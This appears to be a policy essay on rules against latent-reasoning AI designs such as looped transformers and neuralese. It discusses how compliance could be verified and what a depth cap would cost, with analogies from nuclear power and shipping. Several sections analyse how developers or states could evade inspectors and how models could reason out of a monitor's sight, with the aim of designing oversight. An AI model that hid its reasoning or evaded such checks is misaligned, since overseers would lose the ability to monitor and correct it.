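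Leaving out details of the models might matter less for a finding about depth. Once the counting rules are public, an assessor can say that every model it examined had a depth below 40,000 without describing any of them. Readers would lose more in disputed cases, where the answer depended on whether a new kind of internal state counted as readable.

METR has also shown that an assessor with this access sometimes disagrees with the company it assesses. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A dispute over whether a model exceeded a depth cap would be similar.

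OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Neither task, as announced, is to check how a model is built, although Apollo's question about detectability comes close.

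*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had said he would grant. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so the public should at least find out what it could not examine.

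Gyges (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks the authority to be one because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only powers that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called embedded evaluators "the key step" in making commitments to slow down verifiable, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, so the comparison fails on the point that matters most to Gyges.

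### A regulator and a reluctant developer

Companies can withdraw voluntary access to their models. Anthropic had previously worked with the UK AI Security Institute but declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

A law can compel developers to give inspectors access to their code. The July 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, for example, lets the Commission request source code when it evaluates a model. A developer who wanted to break an architecture rule would then have to show inspectors the code for one model while running another, so inspectors must check that the code they have seen matches the model in use.

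An inspector could check whether a company used the architecture it declared by picking past requests at random from the company's logs, running them through the declared code and weights, and comparing the outputs. If an undeclared design had produced the originals, many of the answers should differ. Some may differ even if the company used the declared design, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which occasionally changes a token. The inspector therefore has to allow some mismatches. The check also depends on the logs being genuine and complete.

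Hardware could produce more trustworthy records. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that signs a statement of which program it ran. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use and puts this one about two to three years from deployment. Nvidia already documents the feature for some of its chips, but none of the four large providers Ansari examined offered it through their model services. A certificate tying each output to particular weights would need roughly five to ten more years of research, by Ansari's estimate. Both would identify the program that ran, but someone would still have to inspect it to determine whether its architecture was legal.

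Whistleblowers matter more when a company volunteers no information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives special whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who designs a model's layers may not qualify, and would then have to rely on general employment law. Legislators who adopt an architecture rule should explicitly protect these engineers, who would be the first to know of a breach.

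### States that distrust each other

Verification is hardest when the inspected party is a government with its own intelligence services and chip experts. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system for this case. Its list of rules that the United States and China might agree on begins with keeping chains of thought monitorable and not developing frontier AI with neuralese architectures.

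The system separates collecting evidence from examining it. Network taps copy the data passing between servers in a data centre and compute a hash of each record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. The host country keeps the data, and its rival receives only the signed hashes. Later, the rival picks records at random, and the host must enter the originals into a sealed facility. Computers there check the records against the hashes, rerun the work, and release only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on.

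Random sampling is efficient if the records are complete. Suppose a country uses a forbidden model for one task in every 1,000. A check of 3,000 random records has a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one of those tasks, even if there are millions of records. A country that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time, so it may decide not to take the risk.

False alarms could be as serious a problem as cheating. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it reran 3 million and a harmless fault spoiled one in 100,000, it would raise 30 false alarms daily. Treating them all as treaty violations would wreck the agreement, while dismissing them all as faults would give a cheat an excuse. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, and to test the system to learn which ones are normal.

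To enforce a ban on neuralese, the sealed facility would have to examine the program as well as rerun it. It could calculate the program's depth and disclose only whether it was below the cap. If the definition depended on training, the facility would also need training records. Another of Cankaya's sample rules would require developers to commit to hashes of every checkpoint and its training data, which would make those records hard to forge later.

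Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the whole system, so these figures are targets. It would use existing components and be quick to install, but it would also require guards, sensors and physical inspections, because Cankaya doesn't expect either side to trust the other's chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a related scheme, with special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. It warns of severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. A treaty that exempted military systems would leave some of the most worrying models unchecked.

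Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace some of the rerunning. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements to slow AI development. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve generated proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

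*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving a response adds an overhead of 70 to 95 times the computation of ordinary inference. That is far too much for every response but might be acceptable for spot checks. Proving one response in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9.5% to a provider's computing bill, and proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1%. In September 2026, Ansari put proofs of this kind in the same five-to-ten-year category as output certificates because of their cost for frontier models. That estimate now looks too pessimistic for spot checks.

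A proof that the declared model answered a question doesn't show that the declared model is legal. Anyone can look up how Llama 4 Maverick works, but the developer of a secret design would have to show its structure to an inspector or prove a separate statement about its depth. A proof about one response also doesn't rule out a different model running elsewhere.

This is why it is so hard to hold states to any rule. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against a state that runs its own models, and none adequate. Most of the mechanisms depend on a commercial platform's cooperation, and a state can use its own computers instead. Cankaya's taps and guards would address this at declared sites, but intelligence agencies would have to find the undeclared ones.

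### What outsiders can infer without access

Time per token gives outsiders limited evidence of whether a model loops its layers. If a 60-layer model takes 10 milliseconds to produce a token, looping it to do 120 layers' worth of work should take about 20 on the same equipment. But outsiders don't know what equipment is used, and faster chips or fewer customers sharing each chip could hide the difference. A conventional model with 120 layers would also be just as slow. Timing is even less useful for the designs that add the most depth, such as the full-bandwidth transformer, which adds almost no work per token.

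Tests of what a model can do without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability) measure something closer to what a rule is meant to control. Schulz (2025) proposes arguing that a model is safe by showing that it lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and that monitoring can detect any it gains by using one. A sudden jump in no-CoT capability, like the one reported for Astra, is a good reason to ask about a model's architecture, but it can't prove a breach because better pretraining also raises this capability.

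A low score can't prove compliance either. Some designs carry a state forward only while the model generates text, so the model can't use that state in a test that requires an immediate answer. Testers would need to let the model write something irrelevant first and see whether its answers improved. Even then, a poor result might mean only that the testers hadn't found the right way to get the model to show the ability.

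A regulator could also demand to see a model's written reasoning. Ansari rates this access as "currently deployable" because providers already have the technology. In May 2026, Anthropic could return the raw text to customers, OpenAI supplied only summaries, and Google showed the full text in its console but not through its API. The rating covers whether access is available, not whether it would catch cheating. A second rater gave a rating one step more cautious.

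Ansari also assessed each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary: developers, companies deploying a model, users and people who fine-tune models, each at three levels of ability. Access to reasoning traces was adequate against two, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. It was adequate only against users of low and medium ability, whose attempts at misuse often show up in the model's reasoning. A company that deploys a model can switch the traces off, and someone who fine-tunes it can train it to reason less legibly. Even readable traces would not prove that a model needed to write them.

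### Checking compute and checking test results

Large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, would need roughly 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts. Activity on that scale leaves evidence in chip sales, electricity bills and cooling systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, and the measures it covers include satellite surveillance in visible light and infrared.

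None of this evidence reveals a model's architecture, because a looped model and a conventional one could use the same chips for the same number of days. Inspectors learn about architecture from code and people, which requires much closer access than estimating a data centre's capacity does.

Compute has less of an advantage, however, for checking whether a particular model crosses the threshold. A satellite can show that a building uses 40 megawatts, but not whether the chips inside are training one model, training ten smaller ones or answering customers' queries. To attribute operations to a particular model, an inspector needs the company's records. Cankaya argues that even accurate totals of this kind would not be enough to detect secret development.

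Outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check an architectural claim, provided they have the same model and the same test. OpenAI has released datasets and reference code from its work on monitorability, which helps outsiders run the same test. Getting the same access to the model is harder, because a customer who receives only summaries of its reasoning can't reproduce a result that depends on the full reasoning. In Ansari's survey, no provider cryptographically signed its evaluation results, so readers have to trust that the company tested the model it deployed and reported the results fully. Even with complete access, two competent teams may get different scores because one pushed the model harder, whereas two auditors using the same counting rules on the same code should get the same depth.

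### Internal prototypes and open-weight models

Internal prototypes are hard to check because the inspector has to know they exist. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests would also miss a latent-reasoning model that a company uses for research and never sells. Only a few engineers may know how it works, which makes a whistleblower less likely.

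An architecture rule would be easier to enforce with good compute records. Suppose a company's clusters performed 10²⁷ operations in six months, and the models and services it declared account for 9 × 10²⁶. The missing 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train another model at the American threshold, and an auditor could ask what they were used for. The records would not expose small trials, which could easily fall within the rounding error, but they would make a large undeclared prototype much harder to hide.

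Open-weight models are the easiest to check at release, because anyone can inspect the published design and calculate its depth. Checking becomes harder afterwards, when thousands of people can modify their copies. If they rent computers to do it, the cloud company knows who they are but would have to inspect their code to learn what they had built. For models running on private machines, Ansari finds no shared means of monitoring and falls back on controlling the chips. No inspection before release could establish what someone might turn the model into with further training.

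## What an architecture rule would cost

Even if inspectors could enforce an architecture rule, it might cost more than it was worth. Experiments that give looped and ordinary models the same computing power have mostly found that looped models save much less than press reports suggest, and some have found no savings. Giving up looped models may therefore be less expensive than it would be if they were far cheaper to run, as those reports suggest.

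### Where the large savings come from

In a news report on Astra, Kahn wrote that studies had shown looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Kahn didn't name the studies, and the range looks more like a reduction in parameters. A looped model that performs as well as a standard model twice its size has 50% fewer parameters, and one that matches a model ten times its size has 90% fewer. But running all of a model's layers four times takes four times as much computation as running them once, so a looped model may save a lot of memory without saving any computation.

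Meta's COCONUT showed in 2024 that a model could reason without putting its thoughts into words, as Scribner notes. It used a small model, GPT-2, and did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles but worse on school maths. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn, the first large recurrent-depth model, performed better with extra loops. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) describes ByteDance's later Ouro models as competitive with ordinary models several times their size.

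Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that this is the wrong comparison. They would compare the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model, which runs four loops, with an ordinary model of about 2.6 × 4 = 10.4 billion parameters. For Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters and 32 loops, they suggest 112 billion. That figure is probably too high, because Huginn loops only the middle four of its eight layers, according to *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance. Huginn runs 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers per token, 16.5 times the eight it stores. That suggests a baseline of about 58 billion, so Huginn should still be compared with a model many times its size.

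Even with the extra computation, a looped model may not fully replace a larger one. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter looped model that beat an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, but it reached at most 87.5% of the quality of an ordinary model twice its size.

### Looped models at equal compute

For dense models, which use all their weights on every token, looping seems to waste training compute. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models that each ran the equivalent of about 20 layers per token. Some had 20 separate layers, and others had fewer and looped some of them two, four or eight times. A 410-million-parameter model with four loops took as much compute to train as an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, but predicted text only about as well as an ordinary 580-million-parameter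 one. They estimate that running a block of layers *r* times is worth *r*^0.46 separate blocks, so running a block four times is worth about 1.9 separate blocks but uses as much compute as four.

Looping is more promising in mixture-of-experts models. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (Lee, Biloki and colleagues, 2026) found that looped models of this type scaled better than a standard transformer, because each pass could send a token to different sub-networks, or experts. However, *SMELT* reports that Lee and colleagues' looped model still performed worse than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

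*SMELT* makes the most careful comparison. Its looped models run the middle half of their layers twice, and the researchers kept computation per token, total parameters, and memory for stored keys and values almost equal to those of an ordinary model. In one pair, the ordinary model ran 12 layers and the looped model ran 18, counting repeats. To offset the computation from the six extra runs, the researchers shortened the list of numbers that represents each token from 1,280 to 1,056. This removed parameters, which they restored by raising the number of experts in each layer from 192 to 288.

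Looped models outperformed unlooped ones at every size tested, up to 54 billion parameters. They reached the same loss with 6.8% to 10% less training compute at 10²⁰ operations, and with 14.7% to 18% less at 10²¹. A developer forbidden to use looping would therefore need about 7% to 22% more compute to train an equally good model, a real increase but far smaller than the press figures.

These percentages may not hold for frontier models. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 45,000 times the size of the largest run in the study. The study's extrapolation to only 10²² operations gave savings of about 20% to 24%, but two of the three estimates had margins of error from zero to around 50%.

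Loss may also understate how much looping helps reasoning. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues that compared a 12-layer block run twice with an ordinary 24-layer model. The looped model predicted text less well, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40, but scored 34.3 against 29.3 on maths word problems. In *SMELT* too, benchmark scores improved more than the improvement in loss would predict. If this holds at larger scales, a ban would reduce performance most on difficult reasoning, which is also where overseers most want to see how a model reaches its answers.

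Gao and colleagues report a larger gain, but they compared models given equal training time rather than equal numbers of operations. Their looped model with 20 billion parameters substantially outperformed an ordinary one with 30 billion. By their rough measure, the looped model does 42% more layer computation per token, which they offset in training by using the hardware more efficiently. A company serving the model to customers might not be able to do the same.

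*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Astra's lead was modest on a broader index of coding tasks. Neither result separates the effect of the loops from that of OpenAI's other changes, so these scores can't be used to estimate how much an architecture rule would reduce performance.

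### What looping does to the cost of serving

A developer pays to train a model once, but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that in a standard implementation, both the delay and the memory for keys and values grow in proportion to the number of loops. Researchers have found ways to limit this growth. In *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) looped only the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens. Their model produced about 152 tokens a second with four loops, the same as without looping. Chips often spend more time fetching weights from memory than calculating with them, so reusing the same weights can add almost no time. Bai also matched the speed of an ordinary model, but only with a very small model of about 113 million parameters.

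Other reported savings are less impressive given their baselines. Ruixiang Zhang (2026) cut computation by 22.5% to 48.2% in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, but that is relative to the same looped models run at full depth. *Closing the Loop* (2026) converted a 1.7-billion-parameter model into a looped one that used 22% less computation than an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. Sukthanker and Cameron point out that the converted model still performed worse than a larger ordinary one.

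A looped model can also save money by writing less. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) describes Koi-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can run with one to four loops. Its score on a general index rose from 18 with one loop to 26 with two and 29 with four. Compared with one loop, it wrote 21.8% less text per answer with two loops and 32.7% less with four. According to the paper, this is consistent with the model replacing written reasoning with internal computation.

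Looping saves money if it cuts the number of tokens by enough to offset the higher cost of each one. If it multiplies the cost per token by *c* and cuts the number of tokens by a share *s*, the total cost is multiplied by *c* × (1 − *s*). Suppose a developer's models generate 500 trillion tokens a year at $2 per million, for a bill of $1 billion. The table shows how that bill would change under different designs. The first two rows use Koi-4B's token reduction for two loops, and all the other numbers are invented.

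| Cost per token | Text written | Yearly bill | What a ban would cost the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% higher | 21.8% less | $1,564 million | Nothing |
| 25% higher | 21.8% less | $978 million | $22 million a year |
| 25% higher | 40% less | $750 million | $250 million a year |

The developer would forgo $500 million a year in savings if looping halved the cost of serving, and $900 million if it cut the cost by 90%. In the last row of the table, a developer that followed the rule would pay a third more per answer than a rival that ignored it. This competitive pressure is behind the case for binding every developer.

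All the savings in the table come from text that the model no longer writes. If that text was reasoning, the developer saves money by removing what a monitor would have read. The savings in *SMELT* come from cheaper training and do not depend on shorter answers. A rule could try to allow savings from cheaper training while limiting savings from shorter output.

### Agents that exchange internal numbers

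The most impressive speed-up comes from communication between agents. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the press accounts, first appeared in November 2025 and was a conference paper in July 2026. In one arrangement, four agents acted in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each reasoned in internal states and passed its stored keys and values to the next, and only the last wrote text. The researchers tested this on nine benchmarks with open-weight models of 3 billion to 14 billion parameters.

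The agents finished about 4 to 4.3 times faster than similar teams whose agents communicated in text, and produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens. The widely quoted 14.6% accuracy gain is relative to a single model working alone. Compared with the text-based teams, the average gain was only 2.8% in one arrangement and 4.6% in the other.

A single model is also often the fastest option. On a set of competition maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model alone got 50% right in 421 seconds. A team of four using text got 53.3% in 2,808 seconds, and the team that used latent communication, exchanging internal numbers instead of text, got 56.7% in 688 seconds. A ban on latent communication would therefore be a large burden for a company that already needed teams of agents, and a much smaller one for a company that could use a single model.

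The measured speed-up is fourfold, but Zou and colleagues calculate that reasoning in internal states could be up to 377 times as efficient as reasoning in text for the 8-billion-parameter model. The study used existing models without further training, so models trained to communicate this way might get closer to that figure. A ban could therefore prevent a speed-up of more than fourfold.

### How much depends on the rule

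A cap above the depth of current models would barely restrict developers today. Looping the middle half of the layers twice makes a model about 50% deeper, so the depth of the 60-layer transformer discussed earlier would rise from 5,160 to about 7,740, far below a cap of 40,000. More loops have added little. *SMELT* found that three or four loops did worse than two at equal compute, and in Koi-4B the second loop supplied 8 of the 11 points gained from looping.

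Making ordinary models deeper does not seem to help much either. In the same study, ordinary models given equal compute predicted text best with 12 layers and did worse with 18. These were small models, and the best depth rises with size, but nothing suggests that developers badly want more layers than a generous cap would allow.

A ban on all loops would lose the training savings found in mixture-of-experts models. The loss from banning carried states is unknown because nobody has published a matched comparison at the scale of a frontier model.

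### Costs that benchmarks miss

A strict cap could rule out designs like Yifan Zhang's recurrent looped transformer. Zhang designed its hardware use and reinforcement learning around the carried state, but the benefits of both are unproven, as are the benefits for reasoning. If a law prevented anyone from training a large version, nobody would find out whether it had these benefits.

Legislators could exempt small research models from an architecture rule, but small trials can mislead. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of looping a 6-billion-parameter model. One ran each layer twice before moving to the next, and the other ran the whole stack and then started again. Looping the whole stack did better until about 1.2 trillion training tokens, when looping each layer overtook it. A company allowed only short trials would have picked the worse design.

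Estimates of what developers would lose under an architecture rule also go out of date quickly. Prairie and colleagues tested an older looped design at five training speeds, and it failed to train at four of them. Their own version trained at all five. Schwethelm and colleagues found that running a looped block four times was worth about 1.9 separate blocks, and that adding parallel connections between loops raised this to about 2.5. A legislator who had judged looping by its early results would have thought it almost worthless and seen little reason not to ban it.

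For the same reason, a cap on loops that is harmless at first may do harm later. Prairie and colleagues found that, for a model of fixed size, the best number of loops rises with training compute. A cap written in 2026 could therefore start to restrict developers around 2030, perhaps after researchers had learned to read the internal states that worried legislators. An expiry date would help, but by then some companies would have built their products around the rule and might lobby to keep it, as has happened in older industries.

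Rules with fixed costs tend to favour large companies. If audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 10% for one earning $50 million. Exempting companies below California's revenue threshold of $500 million would limit the cost to 1% of revenue in this example. A large company can also buy more chips to make up for a less efficient design.

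A ban on loops that applied to models of every size would particularly hurt small ones. Sukthanker and Cameron of Microsoft added loops to existing models and trained identical copies without them. The loops raised the accuracy of a model with 0.8 billion parameters from 44.2% to 48.3% but brought no significant benefit at 4 billion or 9 billion. They conclude that adding loops this way is worthwhile only for small models that have no room for more parameters, such as those on a phone. These are among the least dangerous models in use, so a sensible rule would exempt them.

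Restricted work might also move to open-weight developers or other countries. Much of the published work on looping already comes from Chinese institutions, including ByteDance, and an American law would not stop it.

One person can already add loops to a large model. Titus (2026), in *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, did so with a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model, and offers one version as an add-on of about 23 megabytes. In a controlled re-test, general accuracy was almost the same as before, at 82.6% against 82.0%. On planning and bug-fixing tasks, the looped model matched the original's accuracy with half the reasoning text and finished about 9% faster overall. The gains are modest, as Sukthanker and Cameron's results would suggest, but a monitor would have half as much reasoning to read on those tasks.

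This kind of leakage weakens a national rule but doesn't make it pointless. Hobbyists can modify a released model, but they cannot train a new frontier model from scratch, and the largest savings so far have come from designs trained to loop during pretraining. The danger would be greater if researchers who wanted to work on latent reasoning moved to a well-funded company abroad that monitored its models less carefully.

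### What readable reasoning is worth to developers

Any estimate of the tax should subtract the benefits of readable text. An engineer whose coding agent has deleted the wrong file can look through its reasoning for the mistaken assumption. With a latent design, the engineer may have to rerun the task many times to find it. Zou and colleagues wanted to remove the text but evidently still needed it to trace errors, because they added a "debug mode" that turns their agents' internal states back into text.

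These savings could be large. In the most expensive row of the table, the developer gave up $250 million a year, enough to employ 500 engineers at $500,000 each. If readable reasoning saved the developer and its customers more than 500 engineers' worth of debugging, the savings would exceed that loss even without counting the safety benefits. Nobody seems to have measured this, but a large company's customers might easily spend that much time debugging faulty agents.

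Readable reasoning may also help users trust a model, but less so while companies hide the full text or supply only summaries. A lawyer who can't see how a model reached its conclusion gains little from knowing that the developer can. Readable reasoning is also easier for rivals to copy, so the efficiency figures may understate what a rule would cost developers.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying a rule would probably make it more expensive, because developers would by then have fitted their chips and software to latent designs, and customers would be used to the prices. In *SMELT*, the saving from looping also roughly doubled when compute rose tenfold. If that trend continues even partway to frontier scale, a ban will become harder to accept with each new generation of models.

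Waiting would also show whether the savings are real. That could matter a good deal for a total ban on loops, because the current estimates come from models far smaller than the ones the ban is meant for. There is much less reason to delay a generous cap, since it would cost developers almost nothing now and legislators could raise it if deeper models proved both valuable and possible to monitor.

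## Design rules in nuclear power, shipping, telephony and safety-critical software

Regulators in older industries have also had to choose between restricting a design early and waiting for better evidence. American rules for nuclear reactors and oil tankers specify design features. The American wiretapping law requires telephone companies to make their networks open to interception but lets them choose the design. The closest parallel to a depth cap is in safety-critical software, where coding standards forbid a common technique because it prevents engineers from working out a program's limits in advance.

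### Nuclear power

When a reactor's power jumps, the fuel heats up almost at once and the cooling water soon afterwards. Depending on the design, this heating either weakens or strengthens the chain reaction. Criterion 11 of *10 CFR 50 App A*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, requires the net immediate effect to counteract a rapid increase.

The criterion dates from 1971, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. It reflected licensing experience more than any single accident. Most American reactors already used ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons, which keeps the reaction going. If that water boils away, the reaction weakens. Because most reactors already met the rule, it cost most companies little, and nobody can say how many accidents it prevented. A depth cap set well above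 today's models would be similar at first, since it would exclude designs that few developers use.

Criterion 11 specifies a property of the core and leaves engineers to decide how to achieve it. Reviewers who follow the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* check each core design against the criterion, largely by examining calculations. Operators also measure some of the feedback when they start up a newly loaded core.

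The Soviet Union had a weaker rule. Chernobyl's reactor type, the RBMK, used graphite to slow the neutrons, while its cooling water mainly absorbed them. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power rose and more water boiled. A Soviet commission, whose findings the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 1992, quotes the relevant article, under which it was "desirable" that the overall feedback from a rise in power never be positive. If it was, the designers had to guarantee the reactor's safety and have it "explicitly proved".

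They never supplied that proof. They calculated that losing the cooling water would add at most 2 units of reactivity before the reactor shut itself down, but later calculations gave 5. Anything above 1 makes the reaction grow too fast for control rods to stop. Nobody had calculated or measured the effect of boiling below half power, and the accident in April 1986 began at low power. The control rods took 18 seconds to go in fully and, because of their design, could briefly increase the reaction as they entered.

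Three state bodies had nevertheless approved the plant's safety report in 1975. Until 1984, one of them belonged to the ministry that ran much of the Soviet nuclear programme. Engineers at another plant discovered the fault in the control rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but made none. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

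The exception in the Soviet article failed because the designers could claim it without convincing anyone independent. A stricter rule on feedback, without the word "desirable", might also have been broken. The commission found that the reactor violated several mandatory articles, including one that required a reliable way to shut it down. Shah and Dragan's proposal would require AI developers to show that a new design had not made their models harder to monitor. It has much the same form as the Soviet article and would depend just as heavily on who judged the evidence.

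The NRC's review, *Implications of the accident at Chernobyl for safety regulation*, concluded that American plants were different enough to need no new regulations. A few years later the agency had to decide how to handle a Canadian design, the CANDU 3, in which boiling strengthened the reaction, as it had at Chernobyl. An NRC study listed Criterion 11 among eleven American requirements that might cause difficulty for the design.

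In *Issues Pertaining to the Advanced Reactor (PRISM, MHTGR, and PIUS)* (1993), the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety (ACRS) agreed with the agency's staff that this effect was a significant concern but should not automatically disqualify a reactor. The applicant would have to show that the resulting accidents were acceptable or that other features dealt with them, and the staff should state how they would judge this. The commissioners approved the staff's position that July (Chilk, *SECY-93-092*, 1993).

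Canada's answer was fast shutdown, and the CANDU reactor's designers told the NRC that it has to shut down within about two seconds in the worst loss-of-coolant accident. *Power Reactor Safety Comparison*, by Meneley and Muzumdar, describes natural and engineered features that compensate for the effect of boiling. CANDU reactors have operated for decades without an accident like Chernobyl, so a flat ban would have excluded a workable design. However, no CANDU has received an American design certificate, so the exception never went through a full review.

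An AI developer might make a similar argument for latent reasoning, with interpretability tools in place of the shutdown system. But researchers can't yet calculate how well a tool must read internal states to make up for a given amount of latent reasoning, whereas engineers can calculate how many seconds they have to stop a reactor and measure how long the rods take to insert.

Criterion 11 also shows how long a design rule can outlast the technology it was written for. The NRC's *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors* (2018) explains that the criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled reactors and serve only as guidance for other types. One study for the NRC found that slightly more than half of the criteria could apply to other types and the rest needed changing or replacing. Companies with unusual designs could ask for exemptions, but this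 added cost and uncertainty.

In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit any reactor technology. The NRC (2026) announced the resulting rules, Part 53, seven years later. They rely more on risk analysis than the older rules do and, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), will accommodate molten-salt and gas-cooled reactors without many exemptions. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that Part 53 is optional and the older, more prescriptive licensing routes remain.

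The agency has also proposed loosening the older routes. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which the NRC issued in July 2026, would let an applicant justify a departure from the design criteria within its application instead of seeking a separate exemption. The agency says that overly prescriptive requirements have deterred innovation. It estimates that the package would save $1.86 billion, but that figure covers 17 measures, so it is weak evidence of what the design criteria cost. The agency decided against rewriting every prescriptive rule, partly because this could have unintended consequences for reactors already running under those rules. The proposal was apparently still pending in October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had finalised a different rule, its first major change under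 the same presidential order.

A seven-year revision would be far too slow for a depth cap. On the trend described earlier, ordinary models would exceed a cap of 40,000 in a little over four years. If only Congress could change the cap, it might ban conventional transformers before legislators agreed on a replacement.

### Shipping

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Its single hull put only one layer of steel between the cargo and the sea. The US Coast Guard later estimated that a double hull would have reduced the spill by more than half. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

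The Act's requirement, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping*, is a pure design rule. An oil tanker in American waters must have a double hull, with a few exceptions. The statute doesn't specify the gap between the two hulls, which the Coast Guard set in a 1995 rule in the Federal Register. For tankers that can carry at least 5,000 tonnes, the required gap at the sides, in metres, is 0.5 plus the capacity in tonnes divided by 20,000, up to a maximum of 2. A tanker that can carry 20,000 tonnes needs a gap of 1.5 metres. An inspector can check this on the ship's plans and then with a tape measure.

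Congress applied the rule to new ships first and gave owners of existing ships up to 25 years to comply. For example, a single-hulled tanker of at least 30,000 gross tons had to leave service in American waters at 23 years old, and single-hulled ships generally could not operate there after 2010. Ships with only a double bottom or double sides had until 2015.

AI would need a much shorter transition than tankers, which last for decades, because developers replace their leading models within months. A rule that applied only to new models would cover most of the models in heavy use within a year or two, without forcing anyone to scrap a model already in service.

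*The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) examined accidents that the Coast Guard had investigated and estimated that double hulls reduced the average spill size by 62% for tanker ships and 20% for tank barges. That is strong evidence by the standards of safety regulation, and the difference between ships and barges shows how much a design's effect can depend on where people use it.

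But double hulls don't explain most of the long decline in spills. ITOPF, the tanker industry's pollution federation, counted about 25 spills a year of more than 700 tonnes worldwide in the 1970s, about 9 in the 1980s, about 8 in the 1990s and about 3 in the 2000s, so most of the fall came before the Act. Better navigation and tougher liability probably contributed too, and the Act also increased what shipowners had to pay after a spill. Brown and Savage's *The economics of double-hulled tankers* (1996) concluded that double hulls would cost more than the spills they prevented.

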